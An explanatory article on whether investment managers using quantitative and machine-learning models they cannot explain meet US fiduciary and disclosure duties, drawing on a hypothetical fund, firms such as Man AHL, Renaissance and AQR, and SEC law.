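# How fiduciary and disclosure duties handle investment strategies nobody can explain

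## What does it mean that nobody can explain an investment strategy?

A quantitative fund picks its holdings with a computer model. Its staff gather the data, write the code and decide how much money to put behind it, then mostly leave the individual purchases to the program. At some of these funds, the staff cannot say why the program favours one company over another, even though they wrote it. An unexplained strategy is one whose own manager cannot give reasons for its individual decisions, even with full access to the code.

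The money in an investment strategy usually belongs to someone other than the people who run it. A nurse who pays into a workplace pension, for example, is the end investor, the person who eventually gains or loses. The pension scheme's trustees look after the money for its members and hire an asset manager, a firm that invests other people's money (US law calls it an investment adviser). A regulator supervises the asset manager. In the United States, this is mainly the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

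An asset manager owes its client a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the client's interest. This includes a duty of care, to do the job properly, and a duty of loyalty, not to put the manager's own interests first. The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), an order concerning a quantitative manager in California, states that advisers must act in their clients' best interests and "make full and fair disclosure of all material facts". A material fact is one that a reasonable investor would consider important to a decision. Whether the fiduciary duty also requires a manager to understand its own model is a separate legal question.

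### The parts of a model-driven fund

The SEC described the California firm's model as an alpha model, a risk model and an optimiser that made investment decisions "largely without human interaction". Alpha is return beyond that of the market or another benchmark. A hypothetical example shows how these components fit together. Pellworth is a small asset manager that follows 500 companies and revises its portfolio once a month.

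Pellworth starts with data on companies' accounts, share prices and industries. It uses this data to compute a signal, a measurable pattern that a model uses to predict returns. Pellworth's signal compares the growth of a company's unsold goods with the growth of its sales. One shoemaker ranks near the top because its unsold goods grew by 4% last year while its sales grew by 12%.

The alpha model turns the signal into a forecast. In past data, companies in the shoemaker's position beat the average company by 0.40% over the following month, so that is the forecast. The risk model then estimates how much the holdings might swing in value and how far they might swing together. A fire at the shoemaker's factory is a risk specific to that company, while common factor risk, such as exposure to one industry or country, is shared by many holdings. If fifteen of Pellworth's fifty favourite companies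 sell clothes and shoes, one bad season hurts all fifteen.

The optimiser weighs all this up. In a typical version, which *Decision-Induced Ranking Explains Prediction Inflation and Excessive Turnover in SPO-Based Portfolio Optimization* (2026) sets out, the program searches for the portfolio with the highest value of

predicted return − λ × variance − cost of trading

Variance measures the size of the swings. The number λ (lambda) represents risk aversion. The higher Pellworth sets it, the more return a portfolio must offer to make up for its risk. Because of the last term, the fund trades only when the predicted advantage exceeds the cost of trading. The output is a list of target holdings, and the fund's trades are the difference between those and its current holdings.

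Simpler designs don't use an optimiser. The stock-ranking model in *Tabular Deep Learning for Algorithmic Trading* (2026) estimates the probability that each share belongs in a "long" class and in a "short" class. The simulated fund buys the shares ranked highest for the long class and sells short those ranked highest for the short class, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. It splits $10 million evenly between the two groups and repeats this every day, at an assumed cost of 2.2 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade. But a working fund needs more than a ranking. According to the survey *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), an investor has to jointly choose total exposure, shared risk, turnover, financing and whether to trade at all.

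Choosing holdings jointly makes it hard to give a reason for a single trade, even when staff fully understand the strategy, as Pellworth's do. Suppose Pellworth would have to sell a bakery chain to make room for the shoemaker. The forecast for the bakery is 0.25%, so the switch would gain 0.15% before costs. Selling one share and buying the other would cost 0.20%, so the program leaves the portfolio alone. A month later neither forecast has changed, but the fund has bought a supermarket group, and the bakery now adds to a cluster of food companies that tend to fall together. The added risk penalty is enough to make the switch worthwhile, and Pellworth buys the shoemaker. Part of the reason for that trade is that the fund bought a supermarket group.

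### Secret, without a reason, or too complex to follow

People can mean different things when they say that nobody can explain a strategy. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes decision rules that are secret, rules that are "inscrutable" because they are too complex to grasp, and rules that are "nonintuitive" because anyone can read them but nobody can give a sensible explanation of why they work. Pellworth could be in any of these positions.

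In the version above, Pellworth understands its strategy but keeps it secret from clients and rivals. Its researchers believe that unsold goods pile up before a company has to cut prices, and that investors are slow to notice. They could explain this in a sentence or two, but they don't, because competitors would copy the trade and compete the profit away. Firms kept valuable methods secret long before they had computers, and as Selbst and Barocas observe, such secrecy has little to do with machine learning.

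Now suppose that Pellworth drops the inventory signal and has a computer search thousands of accounting ratios for the one that best predicted past returns. It finds the yearly change in prepaid expenses divided by the previous year's unpaid bills. Anyone with the companies' annual reports and a calculator can reproduce the ranking, and Pellworth can state exactly which rule put the shoemaker in ninth place. But nobody at the firm has any idea why that ratio should predict returns.

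The best evidence suggests that a signal nobody can explain may hold up about as well as one from published research. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) matched about 200 predictors from academic journals with signals that they mined from 29,000 accounting ratios without using any economics. They selected ratios with a t-statistic above 2, which means an average past return more than twice its standard error, the usual measure of chance variation. After the original sample periods ended, the published predictors kept 53% of their earlier return on average and the mined ones kept 51%. Predictors explained by risk did no better than mined ones, and if anything somewhat worse.

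Academics do not always explain why a published predictor works. Chen and colleagues found that 23% of the published predictors had uncertain origins. They quote Banz's 1981 paper on the higher returns of small companies, which concluded that "it is not at all clear why" the effect exists. They also found that explanations can come late. The ratios that performed best between 1963 and 1980 all belonged to themes, such as inventory growth, that academics wrote up afterwards, sometimes decades later.

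These results are averages over large groups of signals, so they give Pellworth no assurance about its one odd ratio. After 2004, returns on those best-performing themes were also only about 40% of what they had been before 1981. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that a signal with an explanation is much safer than one without.

In another version of the example, Pellworth feeds 300 inputs into a model made of 2,000 decision trees. Each tree applies six yes-or-no tests to a company, such as whether sales grew by more than 7% or whether the share price is below its level in March, and produces a small positive or negative number. The forecast is the sum of these numbers. For the shoemaker on one day, the forecast is 0.40%, and the code can print the results of all 12,000 tests behind it. That record is complete, but nobody who reads it would learn why Pellworth bought the shares.

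Selbst and Barocas list four mathematical properties that determine how hard a model is to follow, and the trees do badly on each. In a linear model, every extra point of inventory growth changes the forecast by the same amount. In a monotonic one, it always moves the forecast in the same direction. A continuous model has no sudden jumps, and a low-dimensional one has few inputs to keep in mind. Pellworth's trees can jump at every threshold, and the effect of one input can reverse depending on the other 299. No one can run such a model in their head, so it lacks what the computer scientist Zachary Lipton calls simulatability. Selbst and Barocas treat simulatability as a minimum requirement for understanding, and a rather thin one. A person can easily work through the odd accounting ratio in their head, even though there is no reason behind it.

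Both the odd ratio and the trees leave Pellworth with an unexplained strategy, but with the ratio it can at least say what the rule is.

The nurse's trustees may be unable to tell these situations apart, because in every case they receive a brochure about a proprietary quantitative process. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) gives a reason to care about the difference. Writing about firms and agencies that make decisions about people, such as lenders and employers, it argues that deliberate secrecy can hide an agent's pursuit of its own interests, so nobody should take the usual justifications for it at face value. It also argues that people overstate technical opacity, since the operator of even a very complex model can disclose a good deal about it. The argument carries over to funds. Pellworth cannot say why its trees chose the shoemaker, but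 it can hand over the list of inputs, the years of data behind the model and the record of past forecasts. A manager who declines to provide those is keeping them secret, however complex the model is.

### Explaining a trade, explaining the strategy, showing that it works

Specialists distinguish local explanations, which apply to a given case, from global ones, which *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes as giving a general overview of how a system works. For a fund, a local explanation covers one trade, such as why the fund traded a shoemaker's shares, why it did so that day, and why it traded that many. A global explanation covers the whole strategy, including what it tends to buy, how long it holds investments, and when to expect losses.

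A manager can have one without the other. Pellworth might know from long observation that its trees lean towards small companies, hold them for about six weeks and suffer when markets turn suddenly, and yet have nothing useful to report about a single purchase. (Software exists that estimates which inputs mattered most to one forecast; how far to trust it is another matter.)

Analysts can show that a strategy works without either sort of explanation. They usually run a backtest, which simulates how the strategy would have performed on past data. They usually summarize the results with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of that excess return, usually stated per year. If Pellworth returns 8% a year with 10% volatility while safe government bills pay 3%, its Sharpe ratio is (8 − 3) / 10, or 0.5.

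Both tools need many trades and many years because the forecasts are so weak. *SciPhy Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization* (2026) reports that models of daily returns rarely explain even one percent of the variation in data they have not seen before. Assuming normal distributions throughout, explaining one percent amounts to predicting the direction of a share's price correctly about 53 times in 100. The result of a single trade therefore doesn't show whether the model is good or bad. Real track records are also slow to show this. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, the average return takes about sixteen years to reach a t-statistic of 2.

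Backtests are attractive because they produce decades of results in an afternoon, but a researcher can run thousands of them and keep the best. Of 29,000 ratios with no predictive value, about 1,300 would have a t-statistic above 2 or below -2 by luck.

Philosophers of science have defended something close to the view that a good record is enough. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), on machine learning in astronomy, reports the view that one can establish that a black box is reliable without understanding its inner workings. Some fund managers agree. At an industry conference in February 2019, covered in *Quants ‘running into walls’ with AI interpretability*, the investor Michael Weinberg described a spectrum from managers who use machine learning "only when it's entirely understood" to managers who do not need to know why they make money. The standard worry about the second attitude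 is that a model may give the right answer for the wrong reason. *Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns* (2025) cites earlier work on such models, which perform excellently on their training data but poorly in practice.

The worry seems right, though it is easy to exaggerate. Knowing why a signal works is useful mainly because it indicates when to stop using it. If shoemakers all switched to making shoes to order, Pellworth's researchers would have grounds to doubt the inventory signal before it lost any money. They can't explain the prepaid-expenses ratio, so they would have to wait for losses before doubting it. But Chen and colleagues' results suggest that economists' explanations have not, on average, made signals last much longer, so a plausible explanation may raise the researcher's confidence more than the client's returns.

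### Who wants which explanation

*Explainable AI in Finance* (2025), a report from CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, frames the practical question as "explainable to whom?" and answers it separately for six groups. Traders and portfolio managers want to know quickly why the portfolio's exposures have just shifted. Risk teams want to see how the model behaves under stress. Retail investors want a short, plain-language explanation that helps them judge whether a product suits them.

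On this account, the nurse has little use for a local explanation of the shoemaker trade. The trustees have somewhat more use for one, mainly when something has gone wrong. Before they hire Pellworth, they want to know what sort of strategy they are buying, how it could lose money and whether the record is any good. Inside the firm, single trades matter when they are large. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a paper on trading by AI agents, gives the example of a system that suddenly takes a large position, where risk managers and regulators need to know whether a news event, a price pattern or a chain of machine reasoning caused it.

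A company's board has a different concern, model risk, which is the possibility of loss from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. Pellworth's inventory signal, for example, might be sound for shoemakers but meaningless for banks, which hold no inventory. Financial regulators have written most about model risk in connection with banks. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced the older guidance in April 2026. According to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), many of the national guidelines call for directors and senior managers to understand the firm's models well enough to challenge them. For that, they need a global explanation that a director without a statistics degree can follow.

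Regulators want to be able to check a strategy and hold someone responsible for it, but they have not agreed on what an explanation is. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found no common definition of explainability and quote several. US agencies define it as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks and insurers, defines it as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. Pellworth's printout of 12,000 answers arguably meets the American definition in full, but it explains almost nothing by the British one.

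## What have asset managers done with models they could not explain?

Asset managers had to decide whether to trade on unexplained models long before regulators tried to define an explanation. Some refused, and others went ahead. Man Group, a large London firm, refused for about two years before it began trading on such models.

### Man AHL's long test

Man Group runs hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds that can borrow money and bet on falling prices for institutions and wealthy people. About 2012, according to Bloomberg's *The Massive Hedge Fund Betting on AI*, engineers at AHL, its computer-trading unit, had a machine-learning system that did very well in simulations, but they couldn't explain why it made its trades. Man usually moves a promising idea from testing to real money within weeks, but executives kept this one in testing. Luke Ellis, who later became chief executive,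 thought that "I can't tell you why" would never satisfy big clients once the system lost some of their money.

Anthony Ledford, AHL's chief scientist, gave a slightly different account of the delay in Bloomberg's *Hedge Funds Beware*. He described colleagues who doubted that machine learning worked at all, after decades of failing to live up to its hype. His team spent three years building a model and testing it on historical data, often expecting it to fail.

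In 2014 Nick Granger, a senior portfolio manager with a doctorate in mathematical logic, let the system trade a small amount of money from a portfolio he managed. It made a profit, so he kept giving it more. Man eventually allocated hundreds of millions of dollars of client money to machine learning. By 2015 the technology was producing roughly half the profits of AHL Dimension, a fund of about $5 billion, while controlling a small proportion of its assets.

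Man released the system because it now had a record with real money, not because anyone had worked out how it chose its trades. Granger told Bloomberg that he found it satisfying not to know why it made certain trades, since that meant it was discovering things he didn't know. Engineers capped the system's exposure and volatility, and a person examined unusual trades before they went through. An "autopsy tool" helped engineers learn afterwards why the system had made particular decisions.

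The figure of half the profits, though impressive, covers a single year, and the fund that used the system had a mixed record. According to Bloomberg, Dimension returned 7.1% a year in the three years to September 2016, against 3.2% for the average hedge fund and 11% for the S&P 500 index of large American companies. In 2016, it fell 3.1% while the average hedge fund gained 4.2%.

### Renaissance and the ghosts

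Renaissance Technologies, founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, was less troubled by signals it could not explain. The main public account of its methods is Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market*. Zuckerman writes that by 1997 more than half of the signals the team was discovering were ones it could not fully understand, in passages quoted by A Wealth of Common Sense's *Non-Intuitive Lessons From the Man Who Solved the Market*. Some patterns were so faint that the researchers called them ghosts.

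Renaissance added a pattern only if it kept recurring often enough to be worthwhile and earned more than it cost to trade. Because the firm ran everything through a single model, researchers could see at once whether a proposed signal improved the whole portfolio after costs.

These conditions suit a fund that trades constantly. According to Econlib's review of Zuckerman's book, Renaissance's bets worked between 50% and 51% of the time. If wins and losses are the same size, a fund that is right 51% of the time needs about 10,000 independent trades before its edge is twice the standard error. Medallion, the firm's original fund, holds positions for seconds to a few months, so it can collect that many results quickly, while a fund that keeps its shares for a year cannot.

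Renaissance sold outsiders a slower-trading strategy than the one its Medallion fund used. It kept Medallion at around $10 billion because the strategy would not work at a larger size, and by 2005 only insiders still had money in it. That year the firm launched the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund (RIEF) for outside clients. RIEF mostly buys shares it expects to rise, holds them for as long as a year and borrows much less than Medallion. Renaissance did not claim that RIEF would match Medallion, though Bloomberg reports that clients still hoped for some of Medallion's success.

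In 2020 Medallion gained 76% and RIEF lost 19%. Another fund open to outside investors, Renaissance Institutional Diversified Alpha, was down almost 34% by Christmas, according to HSBC figures in Institutional Investor. People who heard a later client call told Bloomberg that executives did not adequately explain why the models had failed or how they would fix them. The executives blamed chance, saying that any fund that runs long enough will eventually have a bad year. Investors withdrew a net $10.1 billion from December through April, The Wealth Advisor reports.

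Bad luck may well have been the honest answer for a firm that trades on weak statistical edges. But a firm whose model had stopped working could give the same answer, and the clients had no obvious way to tell the difference.

There is little evidence of anything improper behind the gap of 95 percentage points between the insiders' fund and the clients' fund, though it also looks bad for a firm that owes its clients loyalty. Zuckerman told Institutional Investor in April 2020 that different strategies and holding periods explained the gap in returns. He added that neither he nor the SEC, which spent two years in the firm's offices after Bernard Madoff's fraud came to light, had seen evidence of anything nefarious. Renaissance Technologies also states in its brochure that its funds for employees invest in RIEF and Diversified Alpha as well as in Medallion, so some staff lost money alongside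 the clients.

Medallion's own record is harder to dismiss as luck. The fund made an enormous number of small trades and, on A Wealth of Common Sense's figures, returned 66% a year before fees over three decades. Econlib's reviewer, the economist Arnold Kling, raises the possibility of luck by pointing out that if thousands of people enter a coin-flipping tournament, a few will flip ten heads in a row without being good at it. That is a fair warning about an investor who became famous for one or two huge bets, but it is much less convincing for a fund that made so many trades over such a long period.

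### Lueck and Asness

Martin Lueck co-founded Man's AHL unit and left in 1995, after Man had acquired the business, partly because he wanted to give investors more information about what was driving the trading models. He went on to co-found a competitor, Aspect Capital, which manages $9 billion. In the Financial Times' 2026 article *Quant pioneer Martin Lueck warns against handing over trading to AI*, he said that he would not put his name or his company's reputation on a system when "I have no idea why it took these positions", and that he needs a hypothesis first. He is happy for researchers to use large language models to organise data and run tests, but not to give the models a pile of data and ask them to find relationships.

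The article contrasted his view with that of Cliff Asness, co-founder of AQR, a quantitative manager in Connecticut. Asness had told the same newspaper in June 2025 that AQR had "surrendered more to the machines". He admitted that it was using patterns its researchers sometimes could not explain.

Asness came to this position slowly. In 2016 he told a conference that he doubted machine learning would replace people in fundamental investment decisions, according to Bloomberg's *AQR’s Asness Says Machine Learning Won’t Replace Stock-Pickers* (2016). He expected it to dominate in high-frequency trading, where a firm can repeat the same experiment many times. By April 2025 machine learning powered about a fifth of the trading signals in AQR's flagship multi-strategy fund, according to Bloomberg's *AQR Bets on Machine Learning as Asness Becomes AI Believer* (2025).

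Asness has said that the lack of intuition bothered him and that he probably slowed AQR down by a year or two. *Cliff Asness on Quant Investing and AI's Role in Finance* (Hopkins, 2025) summarises an interview in which he recalled the colleague who changed his mind. If simple intuition always came out of the model, the colleague asked, "what the heck is A.I. doing?" Owners learn nothing from a model that only confirms what they already believe, and Ellis made nearly the same point about Man's system.

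Cliff Asness's firm, AQR, has handed only part of its share picking to machines. It picks shares using factors, which are characteristics such as a low price relative to profits (the value factor) or a recent rise in price (momentum). Senior researchers used to decide how much weight each factor should get. In a 2025 podcast, Morningstar's *Cliff Asness*, he explained that machines now do much of this weighting, but that they start from factors AQR already believes in. A machine free to make up any factor would "gigantically overfit", he said, meaning that it would mistake accidents in past data for lasting patterns. He told Bloomberg's *AQR’s Cliff Asness Says AI Has Now Taken Over Parts of His Job* (2024) that a manager with limited data still needs economic reasoning, but "if there's a lot of data, you sometimes don't."

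Asness and Lueck both think that a blind search through data is dangerous. They disagree about whether a manager may keep an unexplained pattern that has survived careful testing, and about what to tell clients when it loses money. On the second question, Asness told the Financial Times that the machines had been easier to defend because AQR was enjoying a very good period. In a bad one they would probably be "a little harder to explain", but he thought the change "clearly worth it".

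### Does a reason protect anyone?

The usual argument for requiring an explanation is that it weeds out flukes. Asness gives the example of an old rule for timing the stock market by which conference's team wins the Super Bowl, which he would not bet on however good its record was. For many years, AQR tried to guard against such flukes by giving roughly equal weight to the data and to whether a factor made sense.

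Requiring an explanation can help screen out flukes, as an invented example shows. Suppose that Pellworth, the small manager from the earlier examples, tests 1,000 accounting ratios, of which 50 predict returns. Its statistical test passes 40 of those 50 and 24 of the other 950, so about 63% of the ratios that pass are real predictors. Pellworth then keeps only the ratios that its analysts can explain. If they can explain 32 of the real predictors and 6 of the flukes, the proportion of real predictors rises to 84%. Pellworth loses eight real predictors, but that seems a reasonable trade-off.

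But if the analysts are imaginative enough to think of a reason for 19 of the 24 flukes, the proportion of real signals is still about 63%, and Pellworth has lost eight good ones without raising that proportion. Asking for a reason helps only if analysts sometimes fail to find one for a fluke.

People are very good at coming up with explanations. Zuckerman tells of a Renaissance employee who mistyped an order and bought five times as many wheat contracts as intended, which pushed up the price. The next day analysts and financial journalists attributed the rise to a poor wheat harvest, which was a sensible explanation but wrong.

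Man's favourite story about its system deserves some of the same suspicion. In August 2015, when worries about China set off a sudden fall in share prices, the system first profited from the fall and then bought after American markets had dropped about 3%. Granger says it had learned from previous sell-offs to buy on dips, although nobody had told it to. He may be right, but buying on dips is one of the oldest ideas in investing, and it is the explanation a person would naturally give after seeing those trades.

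Chen and colleagues' finding that published predictors held up about as well as mined ones also suggests that academic explanations are a weak filter. It does not quite refute Lueck, because he wants the hypothesis before the search. A researcher who has to start with an idea might test ten signals in a year instead of 10,000, which would produce far fewer flukes. But this benefit comes mainly from running fewer tests, so a firm that searches widely could get some of the same protection by requiring much stronger statistical evidence.

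Lueck also argues that understanding what drives returns matters particularly under market stress, when a model's behaviour can become harder to interpret, Hedgeweek reports. AQR's experience with value investing is a useful test, because the strategy had a well-known rationale, which is that investors get carried away and cheap shares end up cheaper than they should be. In late 2019 Asness decided to put more weight on value. The strategy then slumped again during the pandemic.

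AQR lost money despite its rationale, which may have made the loss worse by giving Asness the confidence to increase the bet. But he could also test the rationale. If investors were getting carried away, the valuation gap between cheap and expensive shares ought to be unusually wide, and at the end of 2020 it was the widest ever, wider than in the dot-com bubble. A client could check that figure without trusting AQR's model, whereas Renaissance's clients, who lost money in the same year as AQR's, had only the firm's long record to go on. Value investing did well in 2022.

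This seems to be the best argument for Lueck's position, and it sets a fairly demanding standard. A reason helps in a crisis if it implies something people can observe other than the fund's own profits and losses. "The model has found complex relationships in the data" does not meet that standard, and neither do many of the reasons managers give for strategies they do understand.

However, a manager who rejects signals it cannot explain gives up profit. If Renaissance had insisted on reasons in 1997, it would have discarded more than half of its new signals. The unexplained signals are also arguably the best ones to have. According to Advisor Perspectives (2019), the firm reasoned that if it could work out what caused a pattern, others could too, and they would probably already be trading on it.

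That argument was stronger in the 1990s than it is now. A rival can find the same pattern without understanding it by running a similar search on similar data, and many more firms can now do this. Man Group has trained AI agents to work as quantitative researchers, searching 40 years of data for predictors alongside its human staff, according to FIA's *Man Group's Forterre* (2026). Its chief investment officer, Greg Bond, has warned against "cognitive surrender", in which employees rely too heavily on AI output, as Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* reported in October 2026.

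AQR's researchers argue that complexity is itself an advantage. Bryan Kelly, the firm's head of machine learning, and two co-authors claim in "The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction" that models far too complex for a person to follow predict returns better than simple ones. Brown (2025) reports in *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans* that at least six papers challenged the result. AQR reports that in its own research on choosing shares, complex models improved performance by 50% to 100% over a simple linear approach. If that figure is right, investors who insist on explainable models could give up a lot of money. But AQR sells machine-learning strategies, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

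### Do model-driven funds earn more?

Published comparisons give only modest support to the idea that funds using unexplained signals earn better returns than funds run on human judgement. The research firm Eurekahedge runs an index of 12 funds that use AI as a core part of their strategies. Bloomberg reports that the index returned an average of 9.3% from 2011 to 2015. It mostly beat the average hedge fund in those years but often lost to the S&P 500.

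Twelve funds is a tiny sample, and it probably overstates AI's performance, since managers with poor results have less reason to report them to an index. The S&P 500 is also a harsh benchmark for funds that hedge much of their market exposure. More importantly, the index does not separate managers who understand their models from managers who don't. A fund could, for example, use machine learning to read company reports and still have a good reason for every trade.

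Quantitative funds have not outperformed every year since. Knab (2026), in *Opalesque Roundup*, described the first half of 2026 as the best for hedge funds in 13 years, but said quantitative funds struggled.

Douglas Greenig, who founded the quantitative hedge fund Florin Court Capital, thinks a good trader will still usually beat an algorithm in any one market. But a person can manage only about a dozen positions at a time, while a program can look for patterns in hundreds of markets and spread its bets across them. On this view, a model's advantage comes largely from trading in many markets, which a fund can do with signals its staff understand.

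Martin Froehler, a former analyst at the asset manager Superfund, estimated that about 90% of machine-learning algorithms fail in live tests. That is one person's estimate, but it suggests that Man's slow release of money was ordinary prudence.

### No human in the loop

In December 2026 a New York hedge fund called Standard Signal was opening to outside investors under the headline *No human in the loop* (Knab, 2026). Its pitch, on the *Standard Signal* page of its backer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, is that AI researches the world and makes every trade. The firm trains its model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, in this case measured by the market. It advertises a Sharpe ratio above 3 in live trading.

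Standard Signal's claim to be the first hedge fund to work this way is debatable. Markets Media reported that the Tech Trader Fund in San Francisco had completed 12 months of trading without human interaction, though its founder, William Mok, conceded that the operation as a whole was perhaps "99% machine".

A fund can run without human traders and still be able to explain its trades. Pellworth could leave its inventory strategy to run unattended, and its researchers would still know why it bought the shoemaker. Standard Signal promises investors that every decision about their money will be logged and open to audit. Such a log shows what the system did and when, but it may not show why, depending on what the firm records. A model that learns only from profits can learn to trade without any reason a person would recognise.

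Standard Signal has one of Man's safeguards, since its infrastructure enforces risk limits that the model cannot override, but it lacks most of the others. Man tested its system for years and had a person look at unusual trades, and Ledford had to convince sceptical colleagues. Standard Signal started in 2026, so its Sharpe ratio is based on less than a year of trading, and Y Combinator lists its team size as one.

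## Must a manager understand its own model?

A fund with no human traders owes its clients the same legal duty as any other fund. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), still the agency's main account of that duty, covers both automated and human advisers. But it sets no separate standard for models that nobody can explain, so whether a manager must understand its model depends on how one interprets much more general terms, above all "reasonable belief".

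### A duty drawn from a ban on fraud

Congress never spelled out an investment adviser's fiduciary duty. Section 206 of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 forbids advisers to defraud their clients, including through any practice that "operates as a fraud or deceit upon any client or prospective client". The U.S. Supreme Court turned this ban into a fiduciary duty in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc.* (1963).

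A publisher sold a monthly investment report to about 5,000 subscribers for $18 a year. Six times in 1960, it bought shares, recommended them to subscribers as long-term investments, and sold its own shares when the price rose. It did not tell subscribers about these trades. A federal appeals court found that it had no duty to tell them, according to Bronston's *Securities-Investment Advisers Act of 1940-Antifraud Provisions Interpreted*. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that the SEC could get an injunction forcing the publisher to disclose the practice, without proving that the publisher meant to hurt anyone.

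Capital Gains is a case about the duty of loyalty, because the publisher knew why it was trading and hid the reason. An unexplained strategy raises a question about the duty of care, on which there is less case law. When the SEC consulted on its interpretation, the law firm Dechert questioned whether there was enough authority for a federal duty of care, but the SEC went ahead and described one in detail.

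A manager can break this duty without being dishonest. Courts have held that the SEC needs to show only negligence under the part of section 206 quoted above, although another part requires intent or something close to it. Pellworth's sincere belief in its 2,000 decision trees is no defence if a careful manager would have tested them first.

A court could still reject the SEC's 2019 interpretation. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes, so the interpretation now carries weight only to the extent that it persuades a judge.

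### What a careful manager has to do

The manager must first understand what the client wants. For an institutional client, this mostly means the mandate, the written description of the job. If the nurse's trustees hire Pellworth to run a portfolio of American shares, Pellworth has to understand the goals for that portfolio, but it needn't ask about the rest of the pension scheme's money. An unexplained model causes little difficulty here, as long as somebody turns the mandate into limits the program cannot break.

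The manager must also reasonably believe that its advice is in the client's best interest. The SEC expects the manager to consider whether the client can bear the risks, and to investigate enough to avoid relying on "materially inaccurate or incomplete information". It lists factors an adviser would weigh, including cost, volatility, special or unusual features, and likely performance in a variety of market conditions.

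Nearly everything on that list concerns how an investment behaves, so a manager could assess it without knowing why a model chose one share over another. Likely performance in different conditions is hard to assess, because Pellworth can judge the trees only on the conditions that occurred in its data.

The duty to investigate is also harder to meet when a manager doesn't know the reasons for its trades. Suppose a shoemaker splits each of its shares in two, and Pellworth's data supplier records this as a 50% fall in the price. The trees then rank the company near the top. A researcher who understood the strategy might notice that the purchase made no sense and trace the error, but nobody expects the trees' purchases to make sense, so nobody looks. Pellworth can compensate by checking the data directly, for instance by holding back any share whose price moves more than 30% in a day until someone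 has confirmed the figure. It has to build that check deliberately, whereas the researcher using the inventory signal can catch some of the same errors just by reviewing purchases.

A manager that chooses the brokers must also seek the best overall result on each trade and periodically review execution quality. Execution quality is fairly easy to measure, whether a person or a model produced the order.

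Finally, the manager has a duty to keep monitoring the client's investments, and how closely depends on their relationship. The duty is relatively extensive for a manager that runs a portfolio continuously for a fee based on the portfolio's size. The SEC gives the example of a fund that uses borrowing to multiply an index's daily moves. If such a fund suits an ordinary investor at all, the adviser would have to monitor it every day. A similar argument would apply to a model whose behaviour its owner can't predict, though the SEC has not made it.

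### The client may be the fund

A manager owes all of these duties to its client, who may not be the person whose money is at risk. If the trustees hire Pellworth to manage a separate account, the pension scheme is its client. If they instead buy a stake in a hedge fund that Pellworth runs, the client is generally the fund.

This follows from the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Goldstein v. SEC* (2006). At the time, an adviser with fewer than fifteen clients did not have to register with the SEC, and a hedge fund counted as one client however many investors it had. In 2004 the SEC adopted a rule that counted the investors instead. It argued that it could reasonably treat investors as clients because the Investment Advisers Act did not define "client" (Congressional Research Service, 2006).

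The court struck the rule down. One objection, reported in Ropes & Gray's *Court Vacates Rule Requiring Registration of Hedge Fund Advisers* (2006), was that the SEC treated investors as clients only when deciding who had to register. The judges also thought that an adviser who owed a duty to both the fund and its investors would have conflicting duties. If a fund is about to go bankrupt, its adviser should tell it to do whatever it can to stay solvent, but good advice to an investor would probably be to get out.

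The SEC did not ask the full court to reconsider. In 2007 it adopted a narrower rule, listed in *The Lesson of Goldstein v. SEC*, which bars advisers from defrauding the investors in their funds but does not make advisers owe those investors a fiduciary duty. Congress removed the fifteen-client exemption in 2010, so most large hedge fund managers now register anyway. The 2019 interpretation still treats a private fund as the client, as the court did.

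Pellworth must consider whether its trees suit this pension scheme if the trustees have a separate account. If they invest in the fund instead, Pellworth must follow the fund's own guidelines, and the trustees are largely responsible for deciding whether the fund suits the scheme.

### Can testing stand in for reasons?

On a strict reading of "reasonable belief", a manager who can't say why the model favours the shoemaker has a belief about the model but no reasonable belief about the shoemaker. The SEC gives this reading some support by quoting a treatise by the legal scholars Tamar Frankel and Arthur Laby. They divide advice into working out the client's needs, settling on a strategy and choosing the securities, and write that the duty of care relates to each stage. Pellworth could defend its use of the trees as a strategy, but it could say very little to defend its choice of a particular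 share.

Officials have taken positions close to the strict one, though usually about something other than picking shares. In April 2016 the Massachusetts Securities Division said that fully automated advisers might be inherently unable to act as fiduciaries, mainly because they learned too little about their clients. In January 2026 Brian Daly, who directs the SEC's Division of Investment Management, discussed how managers vote their clients' shares. He said that AI able to carry out its own recommendations should not replace human judgement, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026).

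In the same speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (2026), Daly criticised managers' dependence on proxy advisory firms, which recommend how to vote. He admitted that the SEC may have encouraged managers to treat those firms as "a de facto regulatory safe harbor". Someone who favours the strict reading could make the same complaint about models. A manager who adopts every recommendation a model makes without being able to assess any of them has arguably stopped exercising the judgement the client is paying for.

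On the procedural reading, the manager's testing, limits and monitoring are the reasonable basis. The SEC's staff came close to this reading in February 2017 in guidance on robo-advisers, online services that use an algorithm to build and manage portfolios for individuals. The guidance, reprinted in Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017), suggests that these firms adopt written procedures for testing and backtesting their code before use and monitoring it afterwards. The procedures would also cover whether the code performs as the firm has represented, whether a change to it could harm clients, and who oversees any outside company that supplies it.

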